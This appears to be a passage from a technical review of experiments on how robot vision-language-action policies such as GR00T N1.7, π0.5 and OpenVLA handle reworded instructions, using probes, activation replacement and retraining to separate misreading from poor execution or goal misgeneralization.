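Measuring the repair also required complete runs. Kurihara and Sunamoto tried a quicker score that compares the movements a policy predicts from a single starting image. Copying everything except the connector barely changed that score, although it raised completion by 23.0 to 29.5 points in complete runs.

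The repair also made the policies drift toward the cabinet bowl when they were given nonce words. On the cabinet task, they went to that bowl in 24 to 28 of 50 runs and completed the task in 10 to 15. On the stove task, they went to the same bowl, which was the wrong one there, in 18 to 24 of 50 runs. This drift is too weak to explain a completion rate near 100% with real synonyms. But the improvement appeared on the task where the drift was toward the correct bowl, so it remains unclear whether the repair would work as well for a bowl on the other side.

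### The ramekin problem

The ramekin task described earlier gave nearly the reverse result. The robot had to take the bowl next to the ramekin. GR00T N1.7 finished 12.8% of runs with synonyms and 70.9% with nonce words.

If the policy had used the landmark's meaning to finish this task, it should have done at least as well with real synonyms as with made-up words. It did much worse with the synonyms, which would be unexpected even if its target depended only on wording. The synonyms seem to have interfered with a movement that the policy often still completed when given nonsense words. Perhaps their existing associations pulled the policy's internal signals further from "ramekin" than a meaningless string did, but Kurihara and Sunamoto didn't establish the cause.

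The gripper came within 10 cm of the correct bowl in 225 of 250 runs with synonyms, which resembles the cabinet result. But it also came that close in 149 of 151 runs with nonce words and 36 of 51 with the landmark phrase removed. The arm usually approached the correct bowl on this task whatever the landmark word was, so its approach doesn't show that the policy understood the synonym.

A policy given a nonsense instruction can fall back on a default task. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), π0.5 completed some task in 86.5% of runs when the instruction was only "xxx", but it completed the assigned task in just 10.5%. A nonce word can therefore appear to work if the default happens to be the requested task. But a default alone can't explain the ramekin result, because removing the whole landmark phrase cut completion to 7.8%. The policy seems to have needed some word in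 that position, though not necessarily a meaningful one.

The synonym failures still depended on the landmark's vectors. Replacing them with the vectors for "ramekin" before the connector raised completion from 29 of 254 runs to all 251, so the policy could still produce the right movement here too. But this scene had no second task that differed only in its landmark word, so it couldn't be used to test whether another landmark's synonym would send the arm to another bowl.

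The ramekin result rules out a general claim that GR00T N1.7 relies on the meaning of landmark nouns. The stove and cabinet results are still evidence that it sometimes does, since nonsense almost never produced the right choice there. The policy may use the meaning of one noun but respond to another largely regardless of its meaning.

### Where else the pattern might hold

The stove and cabinet tasks were the only two of the ten in LIBERO-Spatial that allowed the full test. Removing the landmark phrase reduced completion to 20% or less on only four tasks: these two, the ramekin task and one with a bowl in the cabinet's top drawer. On the drawer task, the policy finished 239 of 250 runs with the same five cabinet synonyms, so those words don't always cause failures. It also finished 139 of 150 runs with nonce words, so success on this task isn't evidence of understanding.

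The experiment covers one released checkpoint, one pair of tasks and English landmark words, all in simulation. Four of the five synonyms in the replacement experiments belong to the cabinet task. The near-path failures that Kim and colleagues found in π0.5 may be of the same kind.

Results from other versions of GR00T N1.7 suggest that training data strongly affect which words control the robot. The LIBERO-Goal version put the bowl at a newly named destination in 297 of 300 runs. The LIBERO-Spatial version, trained only to put bowls on the plate, still put them there in 196 of 200 runs when the instruction named a different destination.

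When the instruction named a different object, the LIBERO-Object version completed the original task in only one of 500 runs. Jiang and colleagues had found a 90.9% completion rate for the original task with a version trained on all the LIBERO suites. The two evaluations also used different starting positions. The low rate shows that a strong preference for the original object isn't a fixed property of the model. However, Kurihara and Sunamoto didn't record where the arm went, so the rate doesn't show whether the model followed the new instruction.

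They also trained the Spatial version on demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal and varied how often the destination phrase matched the action in three bowl tasks. When the phrase never varied with the action, the policy put the bowl at the named destination in 16% to 19% of runs. When the phrase always varied with the action, the rate was 90% to 95%. With the phrases shuffled, the rate was 32%, about chance for three destinations.

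In the stove and cabinet tasks, the demonstrations already showed both bowls in the same scene, and only the landmark word identified which one to take. Using that word therefore helped the policy match the demonstrations during training, unlike in many other LIBERO scenes.

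## Does the policy still carry the right meaning inside when it fails?

A policy that fails after a rewording may still have registered the right task somewhere in its network. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang claim that this happened in the policies they tested, and that the part that generates actions mishandled the task. If they are right, misreading explains few of these failures. To test the claim, experimenters have to examine the policy's internal signals, because a recording of the arm can't show which task the policy registered.

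### Decoding, replacement and removal

Decoding means training a probe, usually a simple classifier, to predict something such as the requested object from a policy's internal vectors. If the probe works on new examples, the vectors contain information about the object. Replacement, which Kurihara and Sunamoto used on landmark words, means copying vectors from one run into another. If the arm then behaves as it did in the first run, the copied vectors are enough to direct it. Removal means deleting part of a signal. If a failing policy then succeeds, the deleted part contributed to the failure, and what remained was enough for the task.

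A policy can contain information that doesn't affect its actions. Yin and Zhang showed this by giving VLA-Adapter, a small VLA model, a second language input from a text encoder called T5. When both inputs received the correct paraphrase, the policy succeeded in 47.3% of LIBERO-Para runs. Success was 44.0% when only the original input received the correct paraphrase, but 5.1% when only T5 received it and the original input received another task's instruction. The policy therefore barely used the correct instruction from T5.

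A probe's score also depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a control task that gives every word a random label. They reason that only the probe can learn these labels, since nothing in the network's training could have produced them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the information came from the vectors.

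This reasoning has a gap, because a vector that identifies a word also contains enough information to look up that word's random label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% on a control task of this kind, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests suggested that the probe was selective. Jiang and colleagues caution more broadly that a model may not use what a probe can decode, citing Hewitt and Liang's work and a 2022 review by Yonatan Belinkov.

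### The first movements after a paraphrase

Yin and Zhang first measured whether a paraphrase still leads to the right task. They took 100 starting images, ten from each LIBERO-Goal task, and combined each image with all ten canonical instructions and one paraphrase of each. For every combination, the policy predicted an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. They then checked whether the chunk for a paraphrase was closest to the chunk for the correct canonical instruction:

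Retrieval@1 = (1/M) Σ_n 1[argmin_j D(a_n^p, a_{n,j}^c) = y_n]

Here M is the number of cases and y_n is the correct task in case n. The policy produces the chunk a_n^p when given the paraphrase, and a_{n,j}^c when given the canonical instruction for task j and the same image. The bracket is 1 if the nearest task is the correct one and 0 otherwise. The distance D compares two chunks after subtracting an average action and scaling both to the same length. A policy that chose among the ten tasks at random would score 0.1.

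| Policy | Retrieval@1 | Success, canonical wording (%) | Success, paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.675 | 94 | 56 |
| SmolVLA | 0.516 | 92 | 7 |
| π0.5 | 0.941 | 96 | 90 |

All three scores are far above chance, so the paraphrases didn't erase the difference between tasks. But the scores are based on predicted actions, which are the policy's output, so they can't show that the policy represented the right task internally and then failed to act on it. A score near 1 would mean that the output reflected the task, at least for the first movements.

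For VLA-Adapter, the nearest task was wrong in 32.5% of cases, and the policy failed in 44% of runs with paraphrases. Starting on the wrong task could therefore account for most of its failures. Yin and Zhang acknowledge that these averages don't imply that the policy understood the instruction in every failed run, but they don't report a separate score for those runs. SmolVLA fits their claim better, because it began in the right direction about half the time but finished only 7% of runs, which suggests that many of its failures came later.

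The paraphrases were also mild. Nine of the ten keep every object name, and the other only changes "stove" to "stovetop", so matching names could be enough for a high score.

### Supplying the right answer

VLA-Adapter passes the instruction and camera image through a language model called Qwen, and a separate action network of 24 blocks turns the result into movements. Yin and Zhang ran the same episodes with canonical instructions and with paraphrases. In the paraphrase runs, they replaced the Qwen output entering the last block with the output from the matching canonical run. This removed 96.8% of the difference in predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%.

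Repairing the failure by replacing Qwen's output doesn't prove their claim that the correct task survived in the original output and the action network mishandled it, because the replacement brought in the right answer from another run. The replacement could have worked just as well if Qwen had turned the paraphrase into noise or into an instruction for another task.

The experiment shows that VLA-Adapter could perform the movements and that its last block uses this signal to determine the task. When Yin and Zhang inserted the signal for a different task, the predicted actions shifted towards that task. This is evidence against the explanations that the model chose its target from the scene alone or that its difficulty with the movement was purely mechanical. The experiment doesn't distinguish between a breakdown, a misreading and a target that depends on the wording, since any of these could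 put the wrong signal into the last block.

The other two policies have no comparable control point. The best single-layer replacement recovered only 10.5% of the action difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Yin and Zhang had set three conditions for a general breakpoint: task information had to drop at that layer, replacement had to recover at least half of the action difference, and another task's vectors had to redirect the actions. No policy met all three. VLA-Adapter's last block easily met the recovery condition, and another task's vectors redirected its actions, so it presumably lacked the required drop in task information.

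### Removing the disturbance

The removal experiment is much better evidence for Yin and Zhang's claim. They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in Qwen's output that consistently separated canonical instructions from paraphrases. They then deleted these directions from its output on the two remaining tasks, and repeated the procedure with different tasks held out. The average difference in predicted actions fell from 0.436 to 0.228. Deleting 32 random directions left it at 0.439. In 20 complete runs, deleting the estimated directions raised success from 55% to 90%.

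Unlike replacement, removal gives the policy no information about which task to do. The deleted directions came from other tasks, so deleting them can't indicate whether the bowl belongs on the stove or the plate. Something in Qwen's output must already have identified the task, and the rewording added a disturbance that the action network couldn't handle. This favours poor execution over misreading in the runs that removal repaired.

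Success rose from 11 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, which is a small sample. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 7 to 57 percentage points. The random-direction control covers only predicted actions, not complete runs. The result also doesn't show that meaning survived, because a policy that only matches object names could also fail under the disturbance and recover once it is removed. A stronger test would use synonyms for the objects and estimate the directions from sentences that share no new words with the test sentences.

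Yin and Zhang also found a larger effect from removing image information. VLA-Adapter receives the camera image twice, once in Qwen alongside the instruction and once through its main visual route. When they replaced only the image in Qwen with a fixed dummy image, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%, or about 600 more successful runs out of 4,092. Using a fixed natural image instead gave a smaller gain of 7.2 percentage points.

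The policy can't work out what a paraphrase means from a fixed image, so in these extra successes the instruction must still have provided enough information. LIBERO-Para also renames objects, so this evidence is broader than the 20 runs, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from the paraphrases that rename objects. It also applies only to VLA-Adapter, and the remaining failures may have had a different cause.

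### When the wrong task is inside

Some failures begin before the signal reaches the part of the policy that generates actions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examines 45 LIBERO-Goal runs in which a changed instruction led π0.5 to do another trained task. The researchers checked whether the wrong task was already visible in the cache, the set of internal vectors that π0.5's vision-language part passes to its action part.

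For each run, they kept the starting image fixed and computed a cache for each of the ten canonical instructions. They then ranked the instructions by how similar their caches were to the cache for the changed instruction. The task that π0.5 did came first in 34 of 45 runs and among the top three in 43. Ranking the instructions by the words they shared with the changed instruction put that task first in only 22 runs. When the cache comparison mixed scenes, the task came first in 7, probably because differences between the images outweighed differences between the instructions.

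In these runs, the signal reaching the action part already resembled the wrong task. This favours a misreading, or a target tied to the wording, over a correct reading that the action part mishandled. The comparison with shared words suggests that the cache reflects more than word overlap, but it doesn't prove that π0.5 compared meanings, because a network can also learn which word fragments and sentence patterns go together.

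In most cases, the ranking couldn't have identified the correct meaning even if it was present, because all ten candidates were trained instructions and a request for a new task had no matching candidate. The result is also only indirect evidence about rewording, because these requests asked for different tasks, whereas a paraphrase asks for the same task as a trained instruction.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* also tests whether the cache can redirect the arm. The researchers chose 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks where the first task's scene also contained the second task's object. They ran the first task four times per pair, replacing the cache with one from the second task whenever π0.5 generated its next actions. In 109 of 200 runs, the arm ended nearer the second task's object than the first task's. This never happened in 200 control runs. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7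 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs.

No redirected run completed the second task. The replacement cache contained the second task's starting image as well as its instruction, and it never changed as the arm moved. The policy therefore had no current view of the table, which probably explains the failures. The instruction also may not have caused the redirection, because the arm could have been heading for a place that the policy associated with the replacement image.

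Two smaller experiments partly address this problem. In one, the researchers kept the starting image fixed, replaced only the last layer's cache, and measured how the next predicted actions changed. The change aligned better with the inserted task's demonstration than with those of the other tasks (average cosine 0.44 against 0.18, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is no alignment). But the effect was small, and the researchers didn't run the robot in this experiment.

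The other experiment used recorded images from a real robot to test three versions of π0.5. Replacing only the instruction's contribution to the cache redirected the predicted actions in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about one fifth when only the visual contribution was replaced. Instructions can therefore select a target through the cache. It is unclear how much of the redirection in the complete LIBERO runs came from the instruction.

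### When the right name is inside but the scene decides

When Jiang and colleagues asked for an object on the table other than the usual one, the policies mostly still went for the usual one, but their internal vectors encoded the requested object's name. The researchers tested this on 60 combinations of scene and object in simulation and 36 on a real robot. They averaged the vectors for all the words in each instruction and trained linear classifiers to identify the requested object or the scene. On held-out examples, accuracy was essentially perfect for the object and close to perfect for the scene, for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

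High accuracy is unsurprising here because the instructions differed only in the object's name. A probe could identify the milk by recognizing the word "milk", even if the policy did not link that word to the right carton. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) warns of the same problem in grammar research, where a probe can learn that "walk" is a verb by memorizing the word. Jiang and colleagues describe no control task. One that assigned a random label to each object name would probably be just as easy to learn, so selectivity would be close to zero.

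Their probes therefore show that the object's name was still present, but they don't show that the policies linked it to the object. A better test for rewording would train a probe on "stove" and the other canonical names, then apply it to synonyms such as "cooktop". If the probe detected the stove equally well in successful and failed runs, misreading would be a less likely explanation for the failures.

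Such a comparison should also hold the wording constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. It shuffles the labels among internal states from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the position. For a robot, comparing only runs with the same synonym would prevent a probe from predicting failure by detecting a difficult word.

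Jiang and colleagues also tested whether changes in wording affect action generation. They applied the policy's final action-producing step to each earlier layer, using states from one successful run per policy. Random sentences usually changed the resulting actions most, followed by the names of other visible objects and then nouns for absent objects. The wording was therefore affecting the part of the policy that generates actions. But the test measures only the size of a change, not its direction, and size is a poor indicator of understanding because random sentences usually caused the largest changes.

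They then estimated how much the instruction contributes to the actions through attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly one part of the input affects another. On LIBERO, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% for π0.5 and 18.5% to 23.4% for GR00T N1.7. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, π0.5's share was about 1.7%, yet random sentences cut its success there from 72.8% to 48.9%.

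A small share can therefore have a large effect, so a small share is weak evidence that the instruction lacks control. The share also varied little across the LIBERO suites, although the damage from random sentences varied greatly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) similarly reports that replacing an internal signal can have a larger effect than a quick estimate of its influence suggests.

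The same study found that π0.5's internal representations remained stable under changed and even empty instructions. This is compatible with near-perfect decoding, because a probe can identify a word from a small, consistent difference in a vector.

The best internal evidence for a scene-keyed target comes from how the vectors changed during fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues divided the vectors in each layer into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation depended on the scene or on the requested object:

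U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T and U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

R² is the share of variation that a set of labels explains, with S for the scene, T for the requested object and ST for both. U_scene is the share that the scene explains beyond what the object explains, and U_target is the reverse. After fine-tuning, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the object in every analysed layer from the second onwards.

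This fits the arm's preference for the usual object. In one example, the instruction asked for barbecue sauce, but the attention from that name also stayed on the usual object, the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes what caused the arm's choice. To find out, they would need to remove the scene-dependent components during complete runs and see whether the arm then followed the instruction.

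### A broken connection or a wrong goal?

A successful probe doesn't show that such a policy knows the task but fails to act on it. The experimenter trained the probe, and the policy may have no way to use the same information. Removal is stronger evidence of knowledge, because the policy itself used what remained to complete the task.

Removal also helps test whether the policy meets the capability clause in Shah and colleagues' definition. Unlike fine-tuning, deleting directions estimated from other tasks is unlikely to teach the policy what a phrase means. If VLA-Adapter then succeeds, it probably already had the necessary capability. Success after replacing a paraphrase's signal with the canonical one isn't comparable evidence, because the replacement supplies the meaning that the policy may have failed to extract from the paraphrase.

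The definition also requires behaviour consistent with another goal. Yin and Zhang report success rates for VLA-Adapter but not what the arm did in the failed runs that removal repaired. If it began the right task but made the movement badly, the failure was poor execution, and "broken connection" is a fair description. If it competently did another task, the same internal evidence would support the wrong-goal explanation, because the policy had enough information to do what the user asked but did something else.

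The policies that took the usual object have the opposite problem. Their behaviour fits another goal, but decoding the requested object's name from them doesn't show that they could find the object. "Broken connection" may also be misleading, because it implies that the connection once worked. Training on LIBERO-Object gave the policies little reason to connect the name to an object. If they never did, a missing connection and a scene-keyed target are descriptions of the same network, the first in terms of how its parts interact and the second in terms of what the arm goes for.

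For VLA-Adapter's mild paraphrases, failed understanding and a wrong goal are different explanations. LIBERO-Goal training did connect each instruction to its task, and removing the disturbance restored the right behaviour in most of the few runs tested. There is no need to add a wrong goal to the explanation unless the failed runs turn out to show the arm competently doing something else.

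## Does a systematic or easily repaired failure point to a wrong goal?

Deleting parts of a policy's internal signals is laborious, and Yin and Zhang did it for only one small policy. Two simpler arguments don't require examining the network's internals. The first is that a system that fails the same way every time must be pursuing a goal, while scattered errors suggest incompetence. The second is that if a little training removes a failure, the system already had the ability and was using it for the wrong goal.

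### Systematic and random error

Statisticians call the systematic part of an error its bias and the random part its variance. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* applies this split to a policy that receives K wordings of the same request. Write a* for an action that suits the task and A_k for the action the policy produces under wording k:

A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k

Here b_k is the systematic error that comes with wording k, and ε_k is random error that averages out to zero. If the robot executes the mean of the K actions, Ā, its expected squared error is:

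E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ_k b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ_k E‖ε_k‖²

The first term comes from bias and the second from variance. When all K actions come from one wording, b_k is the same each time, so averaging reduces the variance in proportion to 1/K but doesn't change the bias. Averaging over K different wordings can also reduce the bias if their systematic errors point in different directions.

An experimenter can therefore roughly estimate how much of a failure is random by drawing several actions under one paraphrase and combining them. The original OpenVLA allows this because it computes a probability for each of 256 values in every dimension of a movement. The robot can execute the most probable action or one drawn at random from these probabilities. The researchers combined four draws by executing the medoid, the draw closest to the other three, because averaging two good grasps from opposite sides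 of an object would cause a collision. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, with 250 runs per cell.

| Action executed at each step | Canonical instruction (%) | One paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable action | 85.6 | 47.6 |
| One random draw | 82.0 | 51.6 |
| The medoid of four random draws | 86.4 | 58.0 |

Rewording lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 38.0 points. Combining four draws recovered 10.4 of them and left 27.6, which the paper attributes to bias. This split is only approximate. Always taking the most probable action involves no random draw, so only the rise from 51.6% to 58.0% measures the benefit of averaging out noise. The interval for that 6.4-point rise, allowing for differences between tasks, is −1.6 to 14.0 points. The remaining 27.6 points aren't a measurement of bias, because success rates don't add up the way squared errors do and four draws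 remove only part of the variance. Still, most of the loss remained after averaging, so OpenVLA's errors under a given paraphrase look largely systematic.

The paper also concludes that different paraphrases share a bias. When the robot executed the medoid of the actions for three paraphrases, it succeeded in 53.2% of runs, which isn't clearly better than with one paraphrase. But a medoid is always one of the original actions, so it keeps all of that action's error. If one paraphrase pushed the arm left, another right and the third forward, taking the mean would cancel much of the error, but taking the medoid wouldn't. The result therefore doesn't show that the paraphrases push the arm the same way.

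OpenVLA's own probabilities were a weak indicator of these errors. When the researchers executed whichever of four actions had the highest probability, it was the action for the canonical instruction at 37% of steps, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### Coherent failure in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the same split to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. Such systems might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or they might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, summed over questions q_i:

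error-incoherence = Σ_i Variance(q_i) / Σ_i Error(q_i)

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. To estimate it, they put each question to the same model at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the output f is a set of probabilities over the options, y is the correct answer, and f̄ is an average of the outputs. They compare these with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

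Error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

The first term corresponds to bias and the second to variance. For programming tasks, the researchers record which automated tests the model's code passes in each attempt.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions need more reasoning, which could explain the trend, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate.

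The effect of model size was mixed. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, networks learned to imitate an optimizer as it moved step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, as if they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

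Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems on long tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This inference depends on treating errors dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But a model that has learned a false fact will choose the same wrong option every time, and one that can't write a certain function will fail the same test in every attempt. Both would have an error-incoherence of 0 on that item, even though neither has to have a wrong goal to make these errors.

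Scattered errors don't rule out a goal either. A robot whose goal was to get anything yellow might take the gem in one run and the lemon in the next. Its errors would look incoherent when compared with the user's request for the red cup.

Hägele and colleagues recognize some of these limits. They can compute bias only where they know the correct answer, and they say hidden goals still need study. They also divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They think their tasks contained little of the second kind, but worry that it would account for most of the error of capable models where people specify the objective badly. LIBERO training fits neither part well, because its demonstrations are correct but don't show what the policy should do with a new sentence.

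### Why consistency says little about goals

When instructions are reworded, the measured incoherence depends on what the experimenter varies. Suppose an arm always stops 1 cm too far left under one paraphrase and 1 cm too far right under another. If the experimenter analyzes each paraphrase separately, all the error is bias and the incoherence is 0. If the experimenter pools the same movements across both paraphrases, the average position is exactly right, so all the error is variance and the incoherence is 1.

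The measure also reduces to the success rate when runs are recorded only as successes or failures. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its expected squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. π0.5 succeeded in 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate", so by this calculation it was almost perfectly coherent. It would get the same score whether the arm froze, flailed about or neatly carried out another task. A useful version of the test would need to record where the arm went.

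A policy that doesn't understand a word may still err consistently. For example, an arm might freeze at every unfamiliar sentence. When given made-up landmark words, GR00T N1.7 often drifted towards one particular bowl, which would produce a systematic error whenever the user wanted the other. A systematic error could therefore come from a breakdown, a misreading, or a goal tied to the wording or the scene.

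### Changing one word

Watts and Cui looked for regularities in the words themselves. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and the older π0 on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot workspaces. π0's training had already included reworded instructions. A language model proposed the one-edit sets of phrases described earlier, and they kept 15 sets for π0.5 and 26 for π0. They ran each π0 phrase 72 times.

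| Policy | Edit | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" to "turn on the stove" | −94 |
| π0.5 | "plate" to "dish" | −56 |
| π0 | "plate" to "dish" | −19 |
| π0 | "purple" added before "eggplant", first task | +61 |
| π0 | "purple" added before "eggplant", second task | −30 |
| π0.5 | "black" added before "bowl" | −20 |

The smaller effects are uncertain because the results were not corrected for multiple tests. A strict correction for π0.5 would divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 426, the number of pairs tested. Under the paper's own statistical test, the drop in success from changing "plate" to "dish" would still easily be significant, but the 20-point drop from adding "black" would not, whatever the two underlying success rates were.

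The largest drop in the table is odd because "turn on the stove" is the canonical instruction for a task in LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 averages more than 97% on that suite, which would be impossible if it succeeded only 6% of the time on one of the ten tasks, so the low score must come from a stove in another scene. Perhaps the familiar sentence triggered a movement that suited only the LIBERO-Goal scene, while "fire up the stove" did not. This is a guess, since Watts and Cui don't report where the arm went, but unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole explanation when the familiar phrase does worse.

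Some effects of wording were regular enough to be useful. Watts and Cui had a language model turn the scores of thousands of phrases into 10 to 20 written rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each instruction once before the robot moved. On 12 tasks not used to derive the rules, they raised π0's success rate by about 4 to 7 points from a baseline of 23% to 26%, a relative gain of 16% to 27%, using several rewriting models and styles of phrasing. With π0.5, rules from other LIBERO tasks raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten held-out tasks from its fine-tuning data, but made no difference on ten tasks from outside it.

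Rules that transfer between tasks show that a policy's sensitivity is partly systematic, but not that its goal is wrong, because a gap in vocabulary could also produce such rules. Someone who had never learned the word "dish" would have trouble with every request that contained it, and would do better if a friend replaced it with "plate".

Shah and colleagues count a better prompt as tuning, so the successful rewrites are evidence of π0.5's physical ability. But the rewriting model interpreted the original wording, so its success can't show that π0.5 could have connected "hot plate" to the stove by itself.

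The effect of "purple" would be hard to explain with a fixed list of good and bad words, because it seems to depend on the rest of the sentence or the scene. When Watts and Cui asked for rules that held on every task, the resulting set changed few instructions and brought no gain. Rules that only had to help on average worked. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. The capital letter doesn't change the request, so the cause is more likely to lie in how the network encodes text than in what it infers the speaker wants.

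### An hour of training on paraphrases

Averaging could not recover what OpenVLA lost under rewording, so *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* also tried further training. The researchers added a small set of weights to the policy that had failed and trained them for 2,000 steps, which took about an hour. They kept the same LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations and actions but replaced the canonical instructions with 210 paraphrases, 21 for each task. A control policy received the same extra training with the canonical instructions.

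| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial | Canonical (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Withheld paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Control, canonical instructions only | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the original policy's success by 38.0 points and still lowered the control's by 32.0. After training on paraphrases, the policy's success was 2.0 points higher with a paraphrase than with the canonical instruction, which is well within the noise. In a second training run, paraphrasing lowered success by 2.0 points for the retrained policy and by 36.8 for its control. The extra training steps alone therefore don't explain the repair.

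The withheld paraphrases were more conversational, with polite phrases and filler words, and neither policy had trained on them. The retrained policy's success on them shows that it had done more than memorize 210 new labels. It also still relied on the instruction about as much as before. When given another task's instruction, it did the original task in only 2.8% of runs, compared with 2.4% before retraining.

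It is less clear what the policy learned about language. The paraphrases were supposed to keep every object and landmark, so the policy may simply have learned to rely on the words that stayed the same. A program that compares only three-letter sequences can match 88.6% of the withheld LIBERO-Spatial paraphrases to the right canonical instruction, so transfer to these paraphrases doesn't require much understanding.

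The retrained policy may also have become too tolerant of changes in wording. The researcher who checked the training paraphrases by hand labelled some of them as changing the task. These paraphrases lowered the control's success by 40.2 points but the retrained policy's by only 1.9. The paper does not establish whether the labels were right. If they were, the retrained policy now does the old task when someone asks for a different one, but if they were too strict, it is behaving correctly.

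The repair shows that the policy lacked a link between varied sentences and movements it could already perform. The demonstrated movements were the same before and after the repair, and in the control, more practice with them didn't help. The missing link is consistent with a misreading or a target tied to wording, but also with a policy that extracted the sentence's general meaning and then failed because the form was unfamiliar.

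OpenVLA was probably capable of the paraphrased tasks, judging by the quick-tuning criterion of Shah and colleagues. An hour of tuning is short, though nobody measured how long the same tasks would take to learn from scratch. That capability meets one half of their definition of goal misgeneralization. The other half is competent pursuit of a different goal, which the experiment can't establish because it recorded only success rates.

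A quick repair also doesn't imply that the goal was ever wrong. Retraining one connector in GR00T N1.7 fixed runs in which the arm mostly went to the right bowl but then failed to finish. Here, the comparison with made-up words suggested earlier would require training a third policy on a set of nonsense sentences for each task.

### Training on scenes that require a different movement

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tries to repair the other kind of failure, in which π0.5 goes to an object's usual place after the object has moved. Its method keeps the instruction the same and changes the scene so that the robot has to move differently. To make such examples in LIBERO, the researchers mirrored or shifted the objects in a recorded demonstration and transformed the path of the gripper to match. They then replayed the path in the simulator and kept the attempts that succeeded. During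 training, each original demonstration and its altered partner contributed to the same update. With s and a for the original scene and action, s′ and a′ for the altered ones, and L for the usual imitation error, the training loss is the average over pairs of:

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

The instruction ℓ is identical in both terms, so a policy that chooses its movement from the instruction alone can't do well on both.

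The researchers kept π0.5's language model frozen and trained the parts that process images and generate actions. The table compares models trained on the original demonstrations with models trained on pairs, and each result is an average over three training runs. In the swap test, two objects or destinations exchange places and the instruction stays the same.

| Suite | Swap test, original data (%) | Swap test, paired data (%) | Paraphrases, original data (%) | Paraphrases, paired data (%) |
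|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 74.4 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| Object | 38.3 | 70.8 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 55.5 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Long | 12.7 | 34.7 | 91.3 | 92.9 |

Average success on the swap test rose from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, and training on them in pairs added 2 to 5 points on three suites. No swapped test scene closely matched a complete layout in the new demonstrations.

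The same method worked better on a real robot arm. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. The standard policy's demonstrations all used one layout, while the other policies' demonstrations were spread over four. With the objects and the box in new positions, the standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Varied layouts raised this to 30, and pairing them raised it to 35. The standard policy already succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with a reworded instruction, though the rewording was mild.

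Difficulty with language can't explain a failure that occurs under the canonical instruction and goes away while the language model stays frozen. As with the coin in CoinRun, going to the object in the original demonstrations always meant going to its usual place. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. When the researchers increased the original LIBERO data from 25% to 100%, success on the swap test barely changed on three suites and fell on the fourth.

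The scene also has to show which movement is right. In an early attempt on LIBERO-Object, the researchers mirrored the scenes front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success in unchanged scenes fell from 94% to 24%. The policy had received conflicting movements for scenes it could hardly tell apart.

This repair is little evidence about quick tuning, because the researchers trained separate models on the original and the new data for 30,000 steps each, instead of briefly tuning a policy that had already failed. Their result shows that π0.5 can learn to follow a moved object from suitable demonstrations, but not that the failing policy already had that ability. To test whether it did, they could continue training the failing policy on a few altered scenes and compare its progress with that of a model that had never trained on LIBERO.

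They did continue training one standard model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success on the original tasks. Its success on the swap and new-task tests changed by less than 4 points. But the model could still succeed in the original scenes without telling an object from its usual place, so this isn't evidence that it lacked the ability to do so.

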